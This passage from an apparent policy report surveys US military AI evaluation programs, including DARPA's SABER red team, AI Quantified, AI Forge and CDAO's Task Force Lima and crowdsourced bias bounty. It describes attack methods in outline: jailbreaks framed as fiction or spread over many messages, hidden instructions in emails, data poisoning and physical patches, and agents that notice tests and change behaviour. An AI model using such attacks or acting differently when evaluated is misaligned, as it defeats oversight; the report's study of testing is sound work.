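Neither works well for harmful prompts. A tester can count how many words an attacker has changed, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from a safety instruction can reverse it, and translating a request into Portuguese changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning.

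The attacker also doesn't have to stay close to any particular text. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon can present the request as fiction or spread it over twenty messages. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Limiting the length of prompts makes the set finite, but it still contains almost anything a person might type.

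If testers ignored this and took the worst case over all prompts, a safeguard would fail on a request if even one of those 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts got through. Current safeguards would probably all score close to zero, so the scores would not distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones.

Testers can get a more useful number by setting an artificial limit on the attacker. For example, they could take 200 harmful requests and let the attacker add up to 20 tokens to each. The worst case would then be well defined. Testers would still have to search for it, but they could compare two versions of a safeguard fairly. However, the result would cover only attackers who stay within the limit, which real attackers have no reason to do.

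Failure is also harder to define for chatbots. In most of GARD's tests, the model failed when it gave a wrong answer. A chatbot's instructions for making a poison may be harmful because they are correct. Someone has to judge how harmful they are, and two careful graders may disagree about a vague or incomplete answer.

This contrast is easy to overstate, because image attacks can be messy too. A sticker on a stop sign is visible and changes some pixels a lot, and GARD studied such physical attacks because they matter for real systems. But a sticker still has an area and a position, and the sign underneath remains a stop sign, while prompts have no comparable limits.

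GARD's main measure doesn't transfer to language models in any form that would settle whether a model is safe. Much of the testing practice around it still applies, because it doesn't depend on a limit on the size of a change to the input. Testers can fix the threat model in advance, adapt their attacks to the particular defense, keep the people who build the defense away from the scoring, and publish a description of the attacks with the result.

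The software is less useful. A testbed that pairs defenses with attacks is a good design for testing language models, but attacks on image classifiers are of little use against a text-only chatbot. They are more relevant to the many frontier models that also accept images.

The skills of people trained through GARD probably transfer to chatbots better than its code does, since learning to see why a plausible defense fails isn't specific to images. CAISI could easily imitate the test dummies by building a few chatbots with different flaws in their safeguards and having new staff look for the flaws. The idea that people with GARD experience are better at testing chatbots is a guess, though, and would need an experiment to check.

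### SABER takes the attacks outdoors

Laboratory tests can make a model look too safe if the attacks are weak, but they can also make it look too vulnerable. Researchers in a laboratory often have the model's weights and complete control over its inputs. An enemy on a battlefield must obtain information about the model and cope with glare, bad weather and a camera approaching from the wrong angle. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), another call for proposals, therefore treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can achieve. The risks in the field remain "largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* page.

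The program is supposed to build a model red team for the Pentagon, along with tools and procedures that other teams can reuse. Its targets are autonomous ground vehicles and helicopter-type drones that the military could field within one to three years. DARPA names several attack classes:

- Data poisoning, which GARD also covered, is especially awkward for testers here, because a poisoned model may do badly in one particular environment and still perform well on a test range.
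- A physical patch is a printed pattern that makes a model overlook or misread an object.
- Model theft means extracting a model, or enough information about it to build a copy. The thief can then use the copy to prepare other attacks.

The red team can combine these with hacking and with electronic warfare, which means using radio or other emissions to disturb sensors. But it has to attack the AI itself, so taking over a vehicle's steering by hacking it directly doesn't count.

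#### Who attacks, and when

SABER has three technical teams. The first consists of contractors. Most of them develop attack techniques, and one combines the techniques into a toolkit. The second team provides the vehicles and drones. The third, a government team, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and assesses the results. It may include staff from national laboratories and research centers.

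The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with roughly week-long experiments in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the ground exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving vehicle on its way to a destination. In the air exercise, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team starts without passwords or model weights, but DARPA also plans to compare different levels of access. One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving program, and DARPA's answer neither confirmed nor corrected this.

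The government team both attacks the vehicles and assesses the attacks, so SABER lacks the separation that GARD had. This team looks good when the vehicles fail, so its bias should mostly be the opposite of a developer's. That incentive is better for a safety test, but it could still lead the team to exaggerate the danger.

#### What an attack costs

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with a formula:

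ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The θs are weights that can differ between exercises. A higher score is better for the red team. DARPA expects the score to be 10% above the first experiment's result by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine.

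The weights matter a great deal, as these hypothetical attacks on a ground vehicle show. The first set gives performance, time and cost one third each. The second gives 0.8 to performance and 0.1 each to time and cost.

| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE, equal weights | ARTE, performance counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Cheap | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.00 | 1.52 |
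| No attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, doing nothing scores as well as the cheap attack and better than one that cuts the vehicle's speed by 60%. DARPA describes the formula as a way to explore trade-offs, and sensible weights avoid this problem. Anyone who borrows the idea would still do better to publish the three quantities separately.

The idea is worth borrowing because it partly makes up for the missing size limit. A harmful prompt has no natural size, but finding one always takes some time and money. A tester could report, for example, that a team of four got past a safeguard on 30% of harmful requests after two weeks and $5,000 of computing. This result helps distinguish a weak safeguard from a strong one, although it depends on the team's skill and luck, and repeating the attack takes almost no time or money once somebody posts the prompt online.

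#### What has come of it so far

The first contracts came in February 2026, nine months after proposals were due. BAE Systems won $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a research software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 to lead work on physical attacks.

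If the two-year schedule began in February 2026, the ground exercise should run from about June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise should start in March 2027. No results from either exercise appear to be public as of early December 2026. For now, SABER is useful for its design, and nobody can yet say whether the laboratory attacks work outdoors.

#### From vehicles to chatbots

Language models are out of scope for SABER. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, program manager Nathaniel Bastian said that industry was already red-teaming them but paid little attention to older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield. DARPA told a bidder that experience with red-teaming language models would probably have some relevance for SABER. This mildly supports the view that skills from SABER transfer to language models, though DARPA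 was thinking of people moving in the opposite direction.

Bastian's broader argument does apply to frontier models. He thinks testers have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links or the process that retrains it. An AI agent that reads email and uses software tools also depends on systems outside the model. Someone may be able to mislead it through a document it retrieves, even if it resists every hostile prompt a tester types in.

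The repeated experiments could also serve as a model for civilian testing. The first measures what the red team can do with existing tools, and the later ones show how much it gains from months of work on the same kind of target. A civilian tester with a few days before a model's release is in the same position as the red team in the first experiment. If CAISI ran a similar series on a chatbot, it would learn how much a short test tends to miss.

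The printed patches, jammers and vehicles are of little use for civilian oversight, and it is unclear how much of the rest civilians will see. Participants in the exercises need Secret clearances, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. SABER's partners include DOT&E, the NSA and Cyber Command, according to SIGNAL Media, so its lessons will probably spread within the Pentagon first. GARD, by contrast, put its main tools online for anyone to download.

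### AI Quantified and the questions nobody asked

Red teams look for failures one at a time, and benchmarks average performance over the questions they include. Patrick Shafto, who manages DARPA's AI Quantified, wants to know what we can infer from either about cases that weren't tested. In the abstract of his talk *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he wrote that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

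DARPA's *AIQ* program page compares current evaluations to the quizzes people take. A model that answers a question correctly may get a slightly reworded version wrong. DARPA wants a mathematical theory that predicts when a capability will or won't appear and explains why. It also planned to work with NIST on the program.

#### Three levels of prediction

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for proposals, divides the problem into levels.

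For specific problems, researchers use results on some questions to predict results on similar ones. One mathematical tool DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For example, the tank detector's score can't change by more than four times the largest change in any reading. A tank with a score of 0.7 is therefore safe from any attack that changes each reading by less than 0.7 / 4 = 0.175, so a single test covers infinitely many altered pictures.

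At the level of classes, researchers try to predict how a model will perform on whole families of problems and on combinations of skills. For example, they might ask whether a model that can read a table and add numbers can also total a column. A theory that predicted this could spare testers from trying every combination.

The hardest level concerns a model's architecture, its basic mathematical structure. Researchers would work out which architectures suit which classes of problems, ideally before anyone trains the model. DARPA's example of a test question is whether Meta's language model Llama or Microsoft's small language model Phi-2 would do better at logical reasoning.

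DARPA assigned the theory and the evaluation to different teams, and no organization could work on both. The theorists have to predict test results to within 5% of the measured value. If a model scores 80% on a set of problems, a prediction between 76% and 84% is good enough.

#### Capabilities that seem to come from nowhere

This kind of theory could help overseers anticipate dangerous capabilities. Researchers used to think that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew, but DARPA cites work that attributes much of this apparent suddenness to badly chosen metrics.

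Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task in 0.1% of attempts. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in 35%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill may have improved steadily from one model to the next, so an overseer who had tracked the individual steps would have had more warning.

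If the ten steps lead to a working cyberattack, the jump in completed attacks is still real and dangerous, even when the underlying progress is smooth. But the smooth progress makes the jump easier to predict.

#### What the guarantee would cover

AI Quantified's methods fit language models better than the other programs' methods do, because it has studied those models from the start. The program also aims to assess capabilities without access to a model's internals, according to HigherGov's contract listing, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. That would suit civilian testers if a developer lets them use a model but not inspect it.

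The 5% target is less suitable for safety. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in a test, a predicted refusal rate of 95% meets the target, even though it implies that five times as many harmful requests get through (5% rather than 1%). The theorists would have to predict the failure rate itself to within 5%, which is much harder when failures are rare.

Attackers add a further difficulty because they don't stick to typical questions. A Lipschitz limit covers every input in a neighborhood, including hostile ones, but to use it testers need a sensible way to measure the distance between two prompts. The lack of one also stopped GARD's measure from transferring. A guarantee could still be valuable for questions about capability, such as whether a model can carry out a certain laboratory calculation at all, but for a safeguard the overseer would also need a theory of how attackers behave.

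The choice of test models is another limit. DARPA planned to test the theories on Llama and at least one other downloadable model, such as Phi-2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion. It would fine-tune the models first, presumably so that the theorists couldn't rely on what was already known about the public versions. Such models are useful for research but far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, and a theory that holds for them may not hold for an agent that works on its own for hours.

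#### Results to date

DARPA asked bidders to assume a January 2025 start and two 18-month phases. On that schedule, the first phase ended in July 2026. Shafto's abstract announced a review of the first year and "promising avenues" but included no figures. DARPA's program page also doesn't state whether any team has met the 5% target.

Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes a software tool that generates new test questions in text and images, including deliberately difficult ones unlike those a model has seen before. The company planned to present the work as a poster at a workshop in December 2025. Such a tool could help civilian testers even without a theory behind it, because a model can't memorize a test that keeps changing. DARPA encouraged the teams to release their work as open source, which would make it easier to reuse than SABER's.

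### AI Forge and the move to frontier models

DARPA has since started AI Forge, a program that deals directly with frontier models. The program, run with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, funds university projects on six-month cycles. Companies provide access to their models and sit on an advisory board, according to *Frontier AI for National Security*, a slide deck by the program's manager (Marge, 2026). Civilian testers badly want this kind of access, which GARD and SABER never needed. The drawback is that companies have a say in research on how to test their own products.

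According to the research agenda in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), results from today's fixed benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance", and a capable agent may notice that it is being tested and change its behavior. GARD's image classifiers did not pose this second problem because they could not recognize a test. DARPA wants tests in which evaluators change the situation and see how the agent responds.

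Monthly model updates make old test results hard to use, so DARPA also wants researchers to develop "diff testing" for behavior, which compares two versions of a model to find out what has changed. If it worked well, an overseer could concentrate on the differences instead of repeating every test. But a small update might affect behavior that nobody thought to compare.

The program originally covered interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), control and robustness against attack. GovSignals, which hosts a website for the program, now lists assurance as a fourth area. In August 2026, Marge's list of open problems in robustness included defending interactive AI against attackers who adapt, and "credible benchmarking". GARD set out to improve the same kind of measurement for image classifiers seven years earlier. Civilian overseers can copy DARPA's practices and some of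 its software today, but DARPA is unlikely to have a finished robustness test for frontier models.

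## Task Force Lima and generative AI, 2023 to 2024

By the summer of 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, military commands wanted language models for intelligence, planning and paperwork. The Pentagon had to decide how to use these models long before anyone had a finished test for them. On 10 August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima, a temporary team inside CDAO, to work out where generative AI would help and what could go wrong. CDAO also hoped the team would keep commands from duplicating each other's work.

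### What Hicks asked for

Hicks gave the task force five objectives in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023):

- speed up promising projects
- bring scattered research efforts into one community
- evaluate possible solutions
- teach staff to use the technology responsibly
- coordinate with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and companies

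Only one of these is about evaluation, and Hicks used the word in a broad military sense. She referred to a standard Pentagon checklist that runs from doctrine and training to facilities and policy. Evaluation in this sense is mostly about what the organization would have to change to use a tool, and whether the tool works is only part of that. She also wanted the task force to find protective measures and reduce risks.

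CDAO led the work together with the offices for policy, research, acquisition, intelligence and information technology. The memo doesn't name DOT&E among these offices. The charter was attached to the memo, which is unclassified only without its attachments, so the public can read the objectives but not the detailed rules.

### From 180 requests to 15 areas

Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo commanded a core team of about 15 people with nearly 500 contacts across the Pentagon. He described three phases of the team's work in DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. The team first asked the whole department what it wanted from generative AI, then worked with units that had already started using it, and finally turned the lessons into advice for CDAO's council. The team had no authority to publish rules itself.

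By late 2023 the team had collected about 180 proposed uses. Some were ambitious, such as faster analysis of battle damage, but Lugo estimated that about 60% of the requests were simply for a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024). The count reached nearly 230 by spring 2024, and CDAO later spoke of "hundreds" of workflows and tasks. The task force sorted them into 15 areas, which CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page lists under two headings:

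- **Warfighting:** command and control, operational planning, logistics, weapons development and testing, uncrewed and autonomous systems, intelligence, information operations, and cyber operations.
- **Enterprise management:** finance, human resources, supply chains, health care information, legal work, procurement, and software development and cybersecurity.

Lugo's team concentrated on low-risk uses at first. It also tried models in a series of exercises for military headquarters, where staff used them to track changes in a region and compare options for moving supplies.

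Lugo said in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation* that he didn't run experiments to find out whether a model was sentient, which he considered a job for universities. He wanted to know how to fit a model into a workflow. By that reasoning, measuring whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon was presumably also outside his job.

### Road conditions for a chatbot

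CDAO's leaders asked the task force for "acceptability criteria" and a "maturity model" for each use or group of uses. The criteria describe how good a model has to be for a job, and the maturity level describes which jobs it can do. Lugo compared this to self-driving cars, whose maturity depends on the road. A car might manage a dry highway but not an icy street, and a language model might be good enough to summarize press reports but not orders.

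Testing one use at a time works here because the department can reject any use for which a model isn't good enough. A company that releases a chatbot to the public has much less control over how people use it.

### What the task force concluded about testing and risk

CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, the public part of the final report, names four technical problems that limit where the Pentagon can use generative AI. Models make things up, attackers can exploit them, nobody can fully explain their answers, and the techniques for testing them are limited. The task force advised leaders to use the technology only for jobs that suit it, and said users should understand its limits before deploying it where safety or security is at stake.

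The task force recommended that the Pentagon put test staff inside its pilot projects, and that CDAO, with help from DOT&E, look for new testing techniques and adopt them. It also recommended that testing continue after purchase, though it found that procurement rules written for hardware made this difficult.

Embedding testers in a pilot lets them watch real users at work, which is close to operational testing. But it also makes them less independent, because testers who sit with the project team every day may come to want the project to succeed.

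The summary describes no tests and gives no error rates or pass marks. Much more of it is about adoption, especially computing power, skilled staff and faster approvals.

Guidance that CDAO issued in autumn 2023 sets clearer limits on use. The document was internal, but a spokesperson outlined it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. It says each part of the Pentagon should document the risks of each use, justify those it accepts and plan to reduce the rest. Staff may enter only material approved for public release into public chatbots, which rules out personal and health data as well as secrets. They are accountable for decisions they make with AI's help, and the guidance encourages them to check its output and label documents it helped write. The military services could be stricter, and the Space Force temporarily stopped its staff from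 using web-based tools such as ChatGPT for work.

By the end of 2024 the Pentagon relied on three main technical safeguards, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024):

- **Closed networks.** The Air Force and the Army ran their chatbots on Defense Department networks, so that users' questions didn't leak. This protects the Pentagon's secrets but doesn't change what the model can do.
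- **Cross-checking.** Some systems send a question to several models and compare the answers. Suppose two models each get 4% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.16% of questions. But if half of the questions that defeat one model also defeat the other, perhaps because both learned from the same websites, the figure is 2%, more than 12 times as high.
- **Trusted sources.** The model looks up its answers in selected official documents and cites the passage. The reader can then check the answer, though a busy reader may not.

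Breaking Defense concluded that in December 2024 CDAO had effectively declared generative AI safe enough to deploy. DOT&E's test manual, which excludes generative AI, took effect the same month. The two positions are compatible, since a chatbot that summarizes regulations doesn't need the same evidence as a missile. Still, the decision to deploy seems to have rested more on restricted uses and human checking than on test results.

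### The toolkit, applied to an inbox

On 11 December 2024, CDAO published its GenAI Toolkit for officials who run generative AI projects. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a version of the office's 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit, with new or modified questions and 33 additional tools. The GenAI Toolkit starts with a guide for deciding whether generative AI is the right technology, then covers each stage of a project's development and use.

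One of Lugo's examples makes a good test case. He worried about a program that summarizes a person's email but leaves out the message in which the boss orders them to a meeting. An official who wanted to buy such a program might work through the toolkit like this (the numbers are invented):

1. **Prescreening.** An ordinary mail filter can flag every message from the boss and will never forget one. If that is all the official needs, generative AI is the wrong technology. Suppose the office gets so many long messages that it wants summaries anyway.
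2. **Design.** The official writes down what could go wrong and decides what to accept. A clumsy sentence is fine, but a missed order isn't. The official therefore sets a limit, which is that the program may miss fewer than 1% of the messages that require action.
3. **Testing.** By the earlier calculation, this takes 299 trials without a failure. If one message in 20 requires action, staff have to go through about 6,000 old messages to find 299 of them. That is a week's mail for 20 people who each get 60 messages a day. A red team should also send messages with hidden instructions that tell the program to ignore other mail.
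4. **Deployment and use.** The program runs on an approved network, and each summary links to the original messages. Users report anything it missed, and the official repeats the test when the supplier changes the model.

Someone who gets three important messages a day would still lose seven or eight a year at a miss rate of 1%. The official may decide this is too many and tighten the limit, or tell users to keep reading their subject lines.

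This kind of test is possible because a missed order is easy to recognize and the office has plenty of old mail to test on. The weak point is that the project leaders for whom CDAO designed the toolkit do the judging. They usually want their projects to go ahead, and a set of questions can't stop them from choosing a convenient limit. CDAO's separate crowdsourced red-teaming pilots at least brought in people from outside the project.

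### Sixteen months, then a new cell

The task force ran for 16 months, from 10 August 2023 to 11 December 2024, when CDAO closed it and published the toolkit on the same day. GovCIO's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* calls it an 18-month program, but 18 months was Hicks's original deadline, which would have fallen in February 2025. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, spoke of 12 months. She was probably referring to the analysis of use cases, because the final report took longer. Its summary cites a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024.

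The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over with a budget of $100 million from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. CDAO ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley for buying commercial technology. The cell planned to spend $35 million on four pilot projects, $40 million on contracts with small businesses, $20 million on computing and "sandboxes" (protected spaces for experiments), and $5 million on trials with users. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* reported that two pilots were for warfighting and two for enterprise management.

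No part of the budget was for testing alone, though the pilots and sandboxes were supposed to include it. According to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*, the cell would assess whether each technology worked, whether people used it, and whether the Pentagon could scale and sustain it. Plumb also wanted evidence that models didn't behave in unwanted ways. She argued that good testing speeds up adoption, just as better brakes let trains run faster.

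The cell's first director was Jonathan Elliott, who has also led AI assurance at CDAO. In June 2025 he told a conference that the mission was to keep the Pentagon from falling behind industry, MeriTalk reported. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved CDAO under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief that August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, and the cell moved with it. CDAO also signed contracts with frontier developers in 2025.

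The cell's best-known product is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 and gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) credits the cell with the launch. It also says that checking answers against Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of made-up answers, but gives no figures. The platform's security certification covers the kind of data staff may enter, not the accuracy of the answers.

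The cell's work has apparently since moved into CDAO's enterprise division, though the Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced an end to the cell. GovConWire's *How DOW’s AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (2026) still called Elliott the cell's director in March 2026. In May, CDAO's new head, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and that the Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents through it, but he didn't mention the cell. By September, CDAO's *Leadership* page listed no director for the cell, and the man who had led the GenAI.mil rollout was acting head of the enterprise division, a job Elliott had held before him.

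Lugo's team started with low-risk uses, but the uses have since become riskier. According to Stanley, some agents on GenAI.mil now give staff real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Stanley's statement does not include an error rate for these agents.

### What a civilian overseer gains

Civilian agencies that buy AI gain the most. Nearly all of them have finance, personnel, legal and procurement offices, so most of the task force's enterprise areas are familiar to them. A benefits office that wants a chatbot to explain its rules could use the toolkit with few changes. The office should probably have someone outside the project set the passing score.

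CAISI gains much less, because the task force assumed that users would be Pentagon staff. The Pentagon can order them to check a model's answers, keep secrets out of their prompts and take responsibility for the result. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a poison is under no such orders, and checking the answers would make that person more dangerous.

CAISI could still use the idea of acceptability criteria by writing down before a test which result would count as dangerous, for example that novices complete a certain step in making a weapon twice as often with the model as without it. This would make it harder for a developer, or the government, to explain away a bad result afterward. But the task force's work is little help in choosing the threshold. An office that accepts a 1% miss rate for its email suffers most of the consequences itself, while the victims of a chemical attack would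 have had no say in the decision.

The full report might be more useful to civilians than its summary. To write realistic questions, testers need to know what people ask models to do, and the task force collected hundreds of examples from one of the world's largest employers. Only the 15 headings and a few illustrations are public. Congress could ask the Pentagon to release any test results from the pilots and the enterprise examples, which should be less sensitive than the military ones.

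## The Pentagon AI office's test tools and crowdsourced red-teaming

While Task Force Lima collected requests for generative AI, CDAO's assurance staff worked on ways to test AI of all kinds. They wrote guidance for the Pentagon's testers and built them shared software, mostly for testing image recognition. They also hired outside organizations to run crowdsourced red-teaming, in which a large group of people looks for faults in the same models. The red-teaming dealt with chatbots from the start. CDAO has published little about its results except a count.

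### Guidance for testers who are new to AI

CDAO wanted to bring testers without AI expertise to "an ~80-90% solution", according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides. Its main guidance is four frameworks that CDAO (2024) announced that May. Each covers one level of testing:

- the model alone, including its data, its biases and whether its accuracy drifts over time
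- the model inside a larger system, where it has to work reliably and securely with other equipment
- the people who use it, who may trust it too much or be overloaded by it
- the whole system on realistic missions, against realistic adversaries

A model can do well at one level and fail at the next. Suppose a program looks for trucks in 50,000 aerial pictures a day and raises a false alarm on 1% of them. That rate looks good in a model test, but it means 500 false alarms a day, and the analysts may stop reading the alerts.

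The slides also contain advice from programs that CDAO had helped. Testers will almost certainly split their data badly between training and testing the first time, so they should save some for later. Their first choice of metrics will be wrong too. With generative AI, they need to test the person and the model together, because the model's score alone is weak evidence of how well the pair will do the job.

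CDAO called the frameworks a first step and promised more detailed guidebooks with code. Its *Testing and Evaluation* page still listed all four frameworks in July 2026.

### JATIC, a toolbox for image models

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is CDAO's collection of test software. *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) reported that CDAO asked companies for prototypes in November 2022. Pentagon programs had been paying for their own test tools but wanted central support. CDAO found that testers knew too little about AI, that tools were hard to move between the Pentagon's many networks, and that few tools simulated field conditions.

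JATIC tests only models, not the systems around them, because the same model test can serve many missions. It started with image classification, in which a model labels what a picture shows, and object detection, in which it also locates the object. The collection includes the attack tools that GARD helped develop. The table lists some of the other tools.

| Tool | What it does | Open source? |
|---|---|---|
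| XAI Toolkit | Marks the parts of a picture that most affected the model's answer | Yes |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Alters pictures in ways that real sensors and conditions might | Yes |
| rAI Toolbox | Creates altered test data to see how well a model copes | Yes |
| MAITE | Connects models, data and tests through a common interface | Yes |
| RealLabel | Uses a model's answers to find pictures that people may have labeled wrongly | Not in early 2024 |
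| Terminus | Splits data for training and testing without bias across subgroups | Not in early 2024 |
| Gradient | Turns test results into standard PowerPoint reports | Not in early 2024 |

These tools can work together. If a model misses trucks in slightly blurred pictures, the XAI Toolkit may show that it was relying on the road instead of the truck. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes plans to combine tools in this way. Kitware develops the XAI and Natural Robustness toolkits and lets anyone use or modify them.

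MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) is less striking but probably more important. Without a common interface, a team with ten test tools and five models might have to write 50 connections. With one, it needs 15, because each tool and each model connects to the interface once. Anyone can install MAITE with a single command, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Welcome to MAITE’s documentation!*

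Civilian officials may be able to get more than the public versions of CDAO's tools. In 2024 CDAO offered its current tools to anyone with an email address from the military, a .gov domain, or certain federally funded research centers, so CAISI's staff would have qualified. MITRE's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) Joint AI Test Infrastructure* also describes a student project to use or evaluate the tools.

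Access is therefore not the main obstacle for CAISI. MAITE is for supervised learning, according to *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)*, its entry in a software directory. In its standard format, each item of test data has an input such as a picture, a target such as the label "truck", and some background information (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2025). The test compares the model's answer with the target. This works when someone asks a frontier model to count the trucks in a photograph, but not when they ask it to explain a lease, because thousands of different explanations would be acceptable and no single one can serve as the target.

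### Scale AI and the missing right answer

CDAO gave Scale AI a one-year contract in February 2024 to work on that problem. Scale was to develop a way to test language models for military uses such as organizing the lessons in reports that units write after an operation. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024) describes the method.

People from the Pentagon would help write questions and good answers to them. Several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one could expect from someone in the military. Scale would keep these "holdout" sets away from the models and use them to test existing models on truthfulness, world knowledge and other topics. The results would go into model cards. CDAO wanted to automate as much of this as possible, to learn quickly where a new model did well and where it started to fail. Eventually, a model in use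 was supposed to alert officials when it went outside the subjects they had tested it on.

The reviewed expert answers are valuable because they make the standard explicit before anyone sees a model's output, but somebody still has to decide whether a different answer is just as good. The test is slow if people decide, and using another language model instead means collecting more human judgments to check how often it agrees with experts.

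Scale's independence is more doubtful. It had also worked with Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in its announcement it called itself the leading testing partner for frontier AI companies. Scale therefore knows a lot about language models, but it may be reluctant to embarrass its other customers. It also planned to put the Pentagon's tests on its own platform, which could make CDAO dependent on it. Scale has since made the DualChem benchmark with CAISI, so the same concerns apply to civilian testing.

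The Pentagon kept looking for test software after the contract. In early 2026 it worked with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on a project called Mystic Depot. Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, reports that they wanted software that could test any supplier's model, along with benchmarks that the government would define. The benchmarks had to resist gaming and cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. The request suggests that the Pentagon still lacked a general test system of its own two years after the contract. It doesn't prove that Scale's work was poor, since it went well beyond the 2024 contract, including by covering AI agents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes replacing vendor-led pilots with a permanent CDAO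 program that has a shared store of benchmarks.

### The bias bounty

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who find security flaws, and CDAO applied the same approach to bias in language models. Its first bounty opened on 29 January 2024. ConductorAI and the bounty company Bugcrowd ran the contest, which offered $24,000 in prize money. Contestants had to find cases where a chatbot treated people differently because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). The chatbot ran on Meta's downloadable Llama 2 70B, according to VOI's *US Department Of Defense Launches Bounty Program To Find Bias*.

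*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the contest's winner, securingdev, gives the fullest account. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings went on to a final round, where the top three won most of the prize money. Contestants invented plausible military tasks, typed them into a chat window and pressed a button to report a biased answer. The model regularly favored companies led by men with traditionally Anglo-Saxon names, and it discriminated against pregnant women. It tended to pick healthy young men for a medical research project, even though the prompt specified a diverse group.

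In one test the model chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row. The winner put the chance of this happening at random below 0.06%, but it is actually one in a billion, because there are ten ways to choose three people from five and nine more choices have to match the first. This repetition proves that the choice isn't random, but it doesn't show bias, since a model that always picks the first three names on a list would also repeat its choices. To show bias, a tester has to change one characteristic, such as a candidate's sex, keep everything else the same and see whether the choice changes. The winner eventually adopted this kind of comparison.

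Judging the reports was harder than collecting them. One contestant, who also praised the organizers for attempting something new, complained that they had no established categories for scoring bias and no clear rule for what counted. By this account, the organizers rejected some findings because the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely". They accepted about a dozen others, then dismissed them when the winner asked for a correction to the findings' priority. These complaints show that the total number of findings from such a contest depends heavily on the judges. It also depends on how persistent the contestants are, since the winner alone submitted 150 findings.

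CDAO said a second bounty would follow soon. Its later account of the program mentions only one, which it dates to spring 2024, so it is unclear whether the second took place.

### Clinicians test three chatbots

The bounty was part of the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) program, and CDAO's next CAIRT exercise was about military medicine. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran it with the Pentagon office that buys health record systems and the Defense Health Agency, which manages military hospitals. CDAO announced the results on 2 January 2025 in a statement that survives in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

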